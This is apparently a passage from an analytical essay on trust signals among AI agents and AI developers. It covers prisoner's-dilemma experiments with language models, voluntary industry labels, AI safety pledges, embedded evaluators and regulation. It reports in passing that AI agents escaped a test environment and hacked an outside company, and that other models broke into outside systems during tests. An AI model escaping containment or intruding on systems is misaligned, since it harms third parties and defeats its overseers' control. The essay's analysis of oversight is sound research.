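None of these experiments compares how often agents with and without a certain label exploit a partner who trusts them. Chen's comes closest, because agents running on most of the models shared more with members of their own group. A Blue agent could therefore expect better treatment from Blue partners than from Gold ones. But the label became informative only because agents acted on it, and it indicated generosity only towards fellow members, so a Gold agent would have had reason to expect worse treatment from Blue partners than from Gold ones.

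Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found a similar effect with a number instead of a label. They told nine models how similar their partner was to them, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected when the score was 0% and always cooperated when it was 100%.

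An agent can reach this choice out of self-interest if it treats the score as the probability that its partner will choose as it does. With the usual payoffs (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for cheating), let *s* be the score as a fraction. If the agent assumes that a partner who doesn't match its choice will defect, cooperating earns 3*s* and defecting earns 1, so it should cooperate when *s* exceeds one third. If it assumes that such a partner will always make the opposite choice, defecting earns *s* + 5(1 − *s*), so it should cooperate only when *s* exceeds about 0.71. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, though the first was more common.

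Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores even when they were random noise. Two agents that both believe a meaningless score can therefore end up cooperating, which would make the score look accurate. But GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, so a Gemini agent that trusted a score of 100% would cooperate with it and be cheated. This kind of signal works only between agents that respond to it, and the receiver can't tell from the score whether its partner does.

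A model's true name could be more useful than an arbitrary label, because models behave differently. In the board game described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept nearly all its voluntary promises while the smaller Qwen3 model kept very few, so a partner would have had good reason to treat them differently. But these differences vary from game to game, and an operator's instructions can override them.

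### Self-descriptions and signed credentials

In practice, agents mostly learn about one another from ordinary text. Del Giudice and colleagues note that an agent's identity can reach its peers through system prompts, agent names or message headers, all of which depend on whoever sets up the system. Agents from different companies can also publish longer descriptions of themselves. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, each agent has an "agent card", a file that lists details such as its provider and skills. A card without further proof is as easy to fake as a name.

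A digital signature lets the receiver of a label verify who issued it. The issuer signs the label's text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. The receiver still has to know whose key it is. The signature stays valid if another agent copies the label, so an agent should also prove that the label belongs to it, for instance by using its own secret key to sign a random number that the receiver has just chosen.

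The signature proves who issued the label, but not how the agent will act. Suppose 100 agents legitimately carry a developer's name and 80 of them cooperate, while 60 impostors with the same name all defect. A partner that sees the name then has a 50% chance of meeting a cooperator. Signatures that exclude the impostors raise this to 80%, but the 20 defectors with genuine credentials remain. The developer may not know about them, since its customers can give the agents new instructions after it has signed their credentials.

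Signatures can also tie an agent's record of conduct to a lasting identity. In Chen's experiments, giving candidates new aliases separated them from their past records, and most models then judged them by group label alone. An agent with a bad record could exploit this by changing its name and keeping its label. This would be harder if partners required a credential from an issuer that gave each operator only one identity. The agents would not need to see who the issuer was. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from agents but keeping them in the coordinating software for auditing. The same software could check signatures and show each agent only its partner's record.

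## Voluntary labels and pledges in other industries

Only later conduct can show whether the organisations that adopt a label deserve trust, and most AI labels and pledges are too new to have a record of it. Chemical companies, websites and factories have used voluntary labels for much longer, and researchers have compared those that had labels with similar ones that did not. A label can be informative because better organisations adopt it or because adopting it makes them better, but it can mislead if the worst organisations are the most eager to have it.

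### Responsible Care

Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the results. The association could expel companies that ignored the programme, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

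In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied about 1,500 chemical firms with 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Around 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The emissions data came from reports that American law requires large facilities to file. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

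Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. In a second comparison, which used total emissions before and after 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by only about 2.

It is uncertain whether membership slowed firms' improvement. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement relative to similar facilities was no longer statistically significant, but that method relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster than non-members.

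The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions nevertheless fell by almost half over the decade. A member could truthfully advertise cleaner plants, even though membership did not distinguish it from firms outside the programme. Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to obtain certification from outside auditors. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*,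 made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

### TRUSTe and adverse selection

In the late 1990s, websites began to display seals from private organisations that vouched for how the sites treated customers. The best known was TRUSTe. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked TRUSTe's seal, and a stricter one from BBBOnLine, against data from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites, gave each one a fresh email address, and tested any programs it offered for download. A site failed if, for example, it sent floods of email or installed spyware. The sample was roughly the half-million most popular sites.

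| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Trustworthy sites were less than half as likely as untrustworthy ones to carry the TRUSTe seal (a likelihood ratio of about 0.45), so a cautious customer should have trusted a site less if it carried the seal.

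Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which those with the most to hide gain the most from a label, so they seek it more eagerly. Suppose a seal costs 5. A well-known shop gains only 3 because its customers already trust it, while a dubious shop gains 12 from customers who would otherwise stay away. Only the dubious shop buys the seal, which reverses the separating condition from costly-signalling theory. A higher fee would not correct this, but a check that cost dubious shops much more than honest ones, like the audit described earlier, could.

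TRUSTe's checks were weak. It relied largely on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

If customers knew all this, they would ignore the seal and nobody would pay for it, but Edelman argues that some customers learn slowly or not at all. Reputable companies founded TRUSTe, and their good name could attract worse applicants later. In his historical data, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 sites in January 2006. He had no test results from the 1990s, though, so he judged the earlier members by their recent behaviour.

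TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true and the seal still misleading if the applicants started out worse than average and the changes were small.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's rules did not forbid. For example, a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still comply. The seal may have been accurate about privacy policies, while customers took it as a sign of general honesty. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's members might have done worse because they ran more complicated sites, with more ways to fail a test. But when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, TRUSTe's members still did worse.

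BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its result looks better, but the numbers are small. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected if the seal had meant nothing, and the difference is not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the advantage also held among complicated sites, but the figure in his table has the opposite sign. Few sites wanted the stricter seal, and BBBOnLine later closed the scheme to new applicants.

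### ISO 14001

The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, in 1996. A facility that adopts it must review its practices, assign responsibility for environmental problems and plan how to correct them. It does not have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules. A company may declare its own compliance, but certification involves outside auditors, who return every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility.

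Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance. Certified facilities might have differed from the rest before they joined, so Potoski and Prakash first estimated what led facilities to seek certification, including past violations, inspections and emissions, and adjusted for it. They concluded that certification reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

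Without the adjustment, the difference almost disappears. The reported noncompliance rates are 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the others. That gap may be too large, since the average for the whole sample, 96% of it uncertified, is also 11.4%. The finding therefore depends on how well the model accounts for the reasons for joining. Some facilities also obtained their certificates partway through the two years, so part of their record predates certification.

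If the model is right, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without the programme, and joining brought them down to roughly the average. ISO 14001 would then have made the neighbours of certified factories better off, but the certificate would have been a poor signal, of almost no use to someone choosing between two factories.

### The UN Global Compact

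Companies that join the United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, promise to respect principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. A company joins with a letter from its chief executive and then reports on its own progress each year. The Compact does not verify the reports, and it removes a company only for failing to submit them for several years. Its founders meant it to be easy to join and to work through discussion and example.

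Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 American firms from 2000 to 2010. They used ratings by outside analysts, who listed each firm's "strengths", such as a recycling programme or a human rights policy, separately from its "concerns", such as hazardous waste or labour abuses by suppliers. Most strengths are cheap to acquire, but removing a concern can mean changing how the business runs.

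After firms joined the UN Global Compact, their scores for strengths rose by about 1.5 standard deviations relative to non-members, and their scores for concerns rose by about 0.7. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members gained goodwill from the UN label, made inexpensive improvements and neglected the expensive ones.

Only 42 of the firms were members, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. When Berliner and Prakash counted strengths and concerns directly and compared each firm with itself over time, strengths rose by about 15% (not statistically significant) and concerns by about 18% (borderline significant). Joining may also attract scrutiny that leads analysts to notice faults they would have missed, or companies may join because they see a scandal coming. Berliner and Prakash tried to rule out both explanations, partly by using the number of other firms in the same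 industry that had joined to predict membership. But trouble across an industry could both push many of its firms to join and increase the number of concerns recorded about them.

### Costly rules in communes

Unlike these programmes, nineteenth-century American communes often demanded a lot from people who meant to break the rules. Members shared work and property, so each could live off the others' labour, but many communes required them to give up alcohol, certain foods, personal possessions or contact with outsiders. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, counted such requirements in 83 communes and compared the counts with how long each commune survived.

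Religious communes imposed more requirements than secular ones and generally lasted longer. The religious communes with more requirements survived longer than those with fewer, but the number of requirements made no clear difference among secular communes.

Sosis and Bressler explained the contrast using the anthropologist Roy Rappaport's work. Believers treat a sacred rule as beyond question, whereas members of a secular commune can question a ban on coffee and resent it if they find it achieves nothing. The separating condition may also explain the contrast, since daily prayer is much harder for a sceptical freeloader than for a believer, but giving up coffee is about as hard for an idle socialist as for a hard-working one.

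The study is correlational and covers a small number of communes. Survival is also an indirect measure of cooperation, since a commune could fail because of debt, fire or a leader's death. Long-lived communes had more time to add rules and leave records of them, but that should be true of secular communes too, so it does not easily explain why the pattern appeared only among religious ones.

### What the better labels had in common

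Outside audits are the most visible difference between ISO 14001 and the Global Compact, and Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits stopped members from shirking. They had no direct evidence for this, and the later history of Responsible Care suggests that audits are not enough on their own. Berliner and Prakash cite a 2013 paper by Vidovic and colleagues as showing that Responsible Care's members began to pollute less than non-members once monitoring started, but the version published in 2019 found no such effect on average. The evidence on ISO 14001 is mixed too. Berliner and Prakash list one study in which certification did not improve British facilities' regulatory performance, and another that found some evidence that it had no effect on environmental performance.

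Price does not explain the differences either. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and BBBOnLine up to $7,000, yet the sites TRUSTe certified were worse than average, while those BBBOnLine certified were, if anything, better. Before admitting applicants, BBBOnLine checked their past behavior, a test that is harder for bad applicants to pass than for good ones.

King and Lenox cite nuclear power as a stronger case. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. A government regulator backed the institute, which twice passed on its own assessment of a plant. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the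 Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes require pressure from governments or campaigners, as well as clear, impartial evaluation. Responsible Care had no sanction it was willing to use and, before 2005, no outside evaluator. Adding the evaluator alone may not have made it effective.

Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few and share a reputation, so one company's disaster would damage the rest. Companies in a small group also find it harder to hide poor conduct behind a label. King and Lenox describe Responsible Care as a possible "smoke screen" that made 160 companies look alike, but anyone who follows AI can name the leading developers and watch each one. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a careful operator did not lose its market to a careless one. An AI developer that delays a model for an audit may lose customers to a rival within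 weeks.

The speed of AI development also weakens any remedy that depends on learning from experience. Responsible Care ran for about fifteen years before it required certification, and TRUSTe's seal was still attracting new members eight years after untrustworthy sites could first have joined. A developer can release several generations of models in a fraction of that time, and the next generation may have dangers that the label's rules do not cover.

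With so few developers, even a perfect match between a pledge and later conduct could be luck. Suppose three of six developers sign, and all three signatories meet the pledge's standard while the other three do not. If the pledge had no connection with conduct, this result would still occur by chance one time in twenty. Outsiders can judge each developer separately only if they can obtain the relevant facts. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it had joined.

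## What AI developers did after making safety pledges

Since 2023, AI developers have signed three large sets of safety promises. The first is a list of eight commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. The second is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 companies that have signed them. The third is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026.

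The table compares these signatures with seven developers' rankings in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which outside experts graded nine companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 | Place in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | 1 |
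| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Signed | 3 |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Signed | 4 |
| xAI | No | Signed | Signed | 7 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | 8 |
| Mistral | No | Signed | No | 9 |

Six of the seven developers signed the Seoul commitments, including two of the three with failing grades. If we treat the top four as cooperators and the bottom three as defectors, a Seoul signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability that a developer is a cooperator from 50% to 60%. All five American developers in the table signed the Accord, so signing it doesn't distinguish them from one another.

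The top four companies all signed the 2023 commitments and the bottom three did not, but this probably reflects which companies were included in the process more than which were careful. Mistral is French, DeepSeek is Chinese, and xAI had announced itself only days before the first companies signed.

### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each company and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

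The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst at showing that they protect their model weights, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which doesn't fit its scores for individual companies.) They did next worst at rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. They did best at marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half the companies made no such models, and many of that half earned the points by default.

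All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public safety information with the government, and only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority or resources. Members of the UN Global Compact likewise made cheap improvements and neglected expensive ones.

The scores depend on what companies chose to publish. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets zero, even though it may have good security reasons for not publishing. The method can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't show what the pledge changed, since some companies would have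 done these things anyway.

Every company in the study had signed, so it can't show whether signatories behave better than non-signatories. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Every member scored higher than every non-member. Companies got points for membership itself, as a form of information sharing, but each indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, so this can't explain most of the gap. The members' size might explain it, because large developers have more staff to write reports and more models to write about.

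### Seoul frameworks and the AI Safety Index

The Seoul commitments are more demanding. Signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a framework explaining how they would do this by the February 2025 summit in Paris.

By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The eight included the three Chinese signatories it names, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. Outsiders could check this part of the pledge, so they could see a difference between companies that had all signed it.

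*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that did appear on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues think may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. Their more serious criticism is that the commitments are too vague for a reader to predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept them.

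The AI Safety Index covers conduct more broadly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+ on the American grade scale, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Companies did worst on "existential safety", where none got more than a D+ and six of the nine failed, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the grades. No company failed on information sharing, which demands less of companies.

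These grades are expert judgements about governance, transparency and research as well as technical risk, and they do not show that any model is safe. The organisation that publishes them also has a strong view of how developers should behave. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the top four companies in the index, had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. This is the reviewers' most important finding about pledges, and it is easier to check than the grades.

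### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It gave the work to a new "superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to new products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

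The promise specified a number and a date, but outsiders couldn't check the number because they couldn't see how OpenAI divided its computing power. The wording also fixed the amount at 20% of what the company had in mid-2023. If OpenAI's total had since grown tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim that it has time left, although the team it made the promise to no longer exists.

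The public learned of the shortfall only because people left the company and talked about it. OpenAI lost senior researchers and some of its reputation as a result, but nobody outside the company had a contract or law they could use to enforce the promise. The promise still had some value to researchers who joined because of it, since they could at least cite it to their managers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

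Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied safety measures to a model's capabilities and included a promise to pause training if the company's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

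Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not have helped anyone. The company replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals.

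Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, told TIME that he understood the change but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The change is also in tension with the promise Anthropic had signed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, which made no exception for a close race.

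Anthropic's argument fairly describes a prisoner's dilemma, but the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause is valuable mainly because it applies when pausing requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic replaced this one before then. The new version is easier to believe because keeping it would require less sacrifice, but it also commits Anthropic to less, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant.

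The company revised its promise openly, so critics could compare the old and new texts the day the revision came out. OpenAI's shortfall, by contrast, became public only through resignations and leaks.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies were under pressure. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

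Anthropic acted first, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture was an odd choice for an independent evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

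Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

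OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms at both companies.

| Developer and evaluator | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six staff with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings |
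| Anthropic, SecureBio | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six staff for four months, testing whether models could covertly work against their developers | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees say |
| OpenAI, METR | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
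| OpenAI, Transluce | Six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's terms give embedded evaluators less access than most employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees at all. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak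 to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its White House Accord commitments and did not mention Altman's promise. The Accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so this later, vaguer pledge was easier to meet than Altman's.

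Restrictions on talking to staff matter more since October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees slower to tell an evaluator about a problem.

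Like the audit discussed earlier, an embedded evaluator is a useful signal only if a careless developer runs a real risk of exposure. A developer can lower that risk considerably by choosing the evaluator, the questions and the employees who may be interviewed, and still announce that it has an outside evaluator on site.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something that employees said, Apollo can report the refusal, and readers can draw conclusions from it. METR can similarly challenge Anthropic's redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

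By late November 2026, Anthropic had nearly kept its promise with one evaluator but had delivered much less with the others. OpenAI had delivered short pilots with a narrower scope than Altman had promised. Apollo's four months run into 2027. It will be hard to know how much independence the agreements give these evaluators until they publish findings that a developer would rather have kept quiet.

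### The essay and the Accord as signals

Amodei's essay also called for developers to coordinate on slowing down and for governments to cooperate internationally. Neither call committed Anthropic to slow down alone. A developer loses little by saying that everyone should slow down, because it can carry on as before if the others refuse, so a reckless developer could say the same. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both endorsed the essay within days. The promise to embed evaluators was more informative, because Anthropic could keep it without other developers and outsiders could see whether it had.

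Under the Accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. These cost some money, but a company that spends billions on computing power can easily afford a committee and an auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. A careless developer can therefore hire a lenient evaluator and still comply, just like a careful developer that hires a demanding one.

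The Accord contains no penalty for a breach. It is not legally enforceable, and President Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, but unlike the committed developers in Han and colleagues' model, they did not agree to penalise one another for a breach.

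Careless developers may even benefit the most from signing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) interprets the Accord as a sign that no government regulation is coming for now. Strict regulation would burden a careless developer more than a careful one, so if the Accord helps to delay it, the careless developer gains more. TRUSTe's seal attracted untrustworthy websites for much the same reason.

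A missing signature is hard to interpret too. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. They may have declined, or perhaps nobody asked them.

### Pledges as standards and as evidence

Defenders of voluntary pledges can accept most of this and still think the pledges are useful. Critics can judge a company against its public promise, and legislators can later turn the promise into law.

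The first claim has good support. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies only because the companies had signed written commitments. Altman's phrase "employee-like access" was more useful to OpenAI's critics than a page of principles would have been, because they could use the November terms to list what an employee has that an evaluator lacks. But criticism does not always change the outcome, and as of late November the evaluators still had no access to Slack.

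A developer's safety promises can also be used against it in court. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that its promises about safety and security were deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI responded that it had been open about the incident and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI developer has found.

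These are allegations, and a court may reject them. If the state wins, developers will have to assume they can be held liable for statements they thought carried no legal risk, even where no AI law mentions those statements. Their lawyers may then advise them to promise less.

OpenAI has also made safety commitments to state attorneys general, as part of the agreements that let it restructure as a more conventional company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, argues that the commitments cover the kinds of decision that led to the Hugging Face attack, such as how to supervise an untested model. Such a commitment has an advantage over a public pledge because a named official with legal powers received it and can ask whether OpenAI has kept it.

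### Promises that now carry penalties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of the Seoul commitments into law. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks and how it secures unreleased model weights, the area in which the White House signatories had shown the least. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

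A $1 million fine is small in this industry. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, a thousand times as much. If a developer could gain $50 million by releasing a model a few weeks early, a single fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The law probably has more effect by exposing what developers do and embarrassing them in public cases than by fining them.

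SB 53 can penalize a developer for breaking its current safety promises, but the developer can still weaken them, as long as it publishes the changed framework with a justification within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

Penalties are much larger in the European Union. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but the Act's duties apply either way. Those who sign its safety chapter commit to adopting a safety framework,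 securing model weights and, with some exceptions, having independent outsiders evaluate their models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A year later, Meta ranked above xAI and Mistral in the AI Safety Index. Meta's refusal did not indicate unusually poor safety, perhaps because Meta had the same legal duties either way and objected to the code's particular terms.

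| Promise | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Fines in California and the EU |
| Protect model weights | Fines in the EU; in California, if the company departs from its published framework |
| Make no misleading claims about catastrophic risks | Fines in California, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Pause if safeguards are inadequate | In California, only while the promise remains in the company's framework; in the EU, fines for failing to keep serious risks acceptable |
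| Let outsiders evaluate models | Fines in the EU for some models; none for failing to give "employee-like access" |
| Spend a fixed share of computing power on safety | None |
| Set up the Accord's four layers of control | None under the Accord itself |

Legislators have mostly written into law the promises that were easiest to specify and check, such as publishing a document. Developers still largely decide for themselves whether to keep the most burdensome promises, which are to stop when it is unsafe to continue and to let outsiders inspect whatever they like.

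## Cases in which AI developers paid a visible cost

Signing the Accord cost a developer almost nothing, but stopping a training run or holding back a finished model immediately costs money. To interpret such an act, an observer needs to know how much it cost, whether a defector in the same position would have done it too, whether the developer could reverse it, and what else might explain it.

### Claude and the GPT-4 system card

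CSET compared two language-model releases of March 2023. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, a long document on the model's dangers and the company's efforts to reduce them. CSET judged that researchers found it useful but that it did little to persuade a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company's launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had started a rush among its competitors. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but used it for research and released it only after others had similar products. CSET treated the lost revenue as an installment cost and the delay as the more credible signal.

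Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET paper, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Sam Altman objected to the comparison. Her board seat makes the criticism hard to dismiss as partisan, but the case for Anthropic's delay also has weaknesses.

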